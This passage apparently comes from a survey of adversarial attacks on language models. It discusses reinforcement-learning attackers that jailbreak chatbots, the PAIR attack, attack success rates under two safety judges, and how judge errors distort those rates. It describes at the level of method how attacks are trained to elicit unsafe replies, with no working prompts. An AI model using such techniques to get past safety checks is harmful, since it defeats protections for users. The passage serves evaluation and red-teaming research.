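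The classifier's robustness depended on two details of the training. When Gao and colleagues used only the latest attacker's replies and started each attacker from the previous one, the classifier lost its resistance to earlier attacks and scored 41.0% against the strongest attacker. In another version, they left out the measures that encouraged varied replies, and the classifier scored only 35.0% because the attackers tended to find one type of reply that worked in most conversations, much like a universal trigger phrase.

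However, a machine-written reply can be good. If the classifier mistakes a good machine reply for a human one, that counts as an error, even though a judge of quality should score the reply highly. The label is certain to be correct about who wrote the reply, but it becomes a worse measure of quality as dialogue models improve.

### RL-Attack on classifiers and chatbots

RL-Attack allows a more direct comparison, because Chen and colleagues used it on both BERT classifiers and chatbots. They report that the two versions use the same attacker network, training method and search, and differ only in the reward and the test of success. An attack on an NLI classifier succeeds when the label changes to a wrong one, while an attack on a chatbot succeeds when a judge model classifies the reply to a harmful request as unsafe.

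The NLI attacker trains against its eventual target, but to save money, the chatbot attacker trains against Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier. Chen and colleagues then test whether the attack transfers to the chatbots. The weaker results on some chatbots could therefore reflect poor transfer as well as greater robustness.

Chen and colleagues ran each attack with two judges, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's Moderation API. The table gives the percentage of requests whose replies the judge classified as unsafe. PAIR, a competing attack, rewrites the whole request.

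| Chatbot | Llama Guard, RL-Attack | Llama Guard, PAIR | Moderation API, RL-Attack | Moderation API, PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 18.0 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.4 | 22.4 | 16.0 | 3.0 |

The choice of judge affects the measured success rate as much as the choice of attack does. RL-Attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo is 88.5% with one judge and 58.0% with the other. On two of the three chatbots, changing the judge also changes which attack looks stronger. The reversal on GPT-3.5-Turbo depends on a two-point difference, which is within the margin of error, but the reversal on GPT-5.4-mini is large.

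A judge can make two kinds of error. If s is the true share of unsafe replies, m the share of unsafe replies that the judge misses and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the measured success rate is

s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

Suppose 10% of the replies are unsafe, and the judge misses 20% of these and flags 5% of the safe ones. The measured rate is then 8% + 4.5% = 12.5%. This is close to the true 10%, but more than a third of the counted successes are false alarms. That share grows as the true rate falls, so false alarms are a particular problem in tests of well-defended chatbots.

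Henderson and colleagues had to correct a hate-speech detector that falsely flagged Ubuntu users' remarks about "killing" a program. Misses are also likely, for example when a reply gives harmful information in neutral language.

This search keeps trying new versions of a request until the judge flags a reply, which makes false alarms more common, just as a synonym attack tends to find the mistakes of its similarity filter. The 7.4% for GPT-5.4-mini suggests that Llama Guard seldom raises false alarms on that chatbot's replies, but its error rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies could be quite different.

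The published figures do not show which judge is more accurate. Each judge decided when its own attacks stopped, so the two rated different sets of replies. Chen and colleagues report no human check of either judge. They also cut replies off after 96 tokens, so a judge might see a reply that seems to comply but not whether it goes on to say anything harmful. Their results include no figures for the unaltered requests, so some of the unsafe replies might have occurred without an attack.

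The labels in the NLI results can be wrong too, but any reader can check an edited pair of sentences against the three possible labels. To check a chatbot's judge, people would first have to agree on what counts as an unsafe reply, then apply that standard to a sample of the judge's decisions. Wallace and colleagues read their 100 GPT-2 outputs, which makes their 63% easier to interpret than a rate from an unchecked judge.
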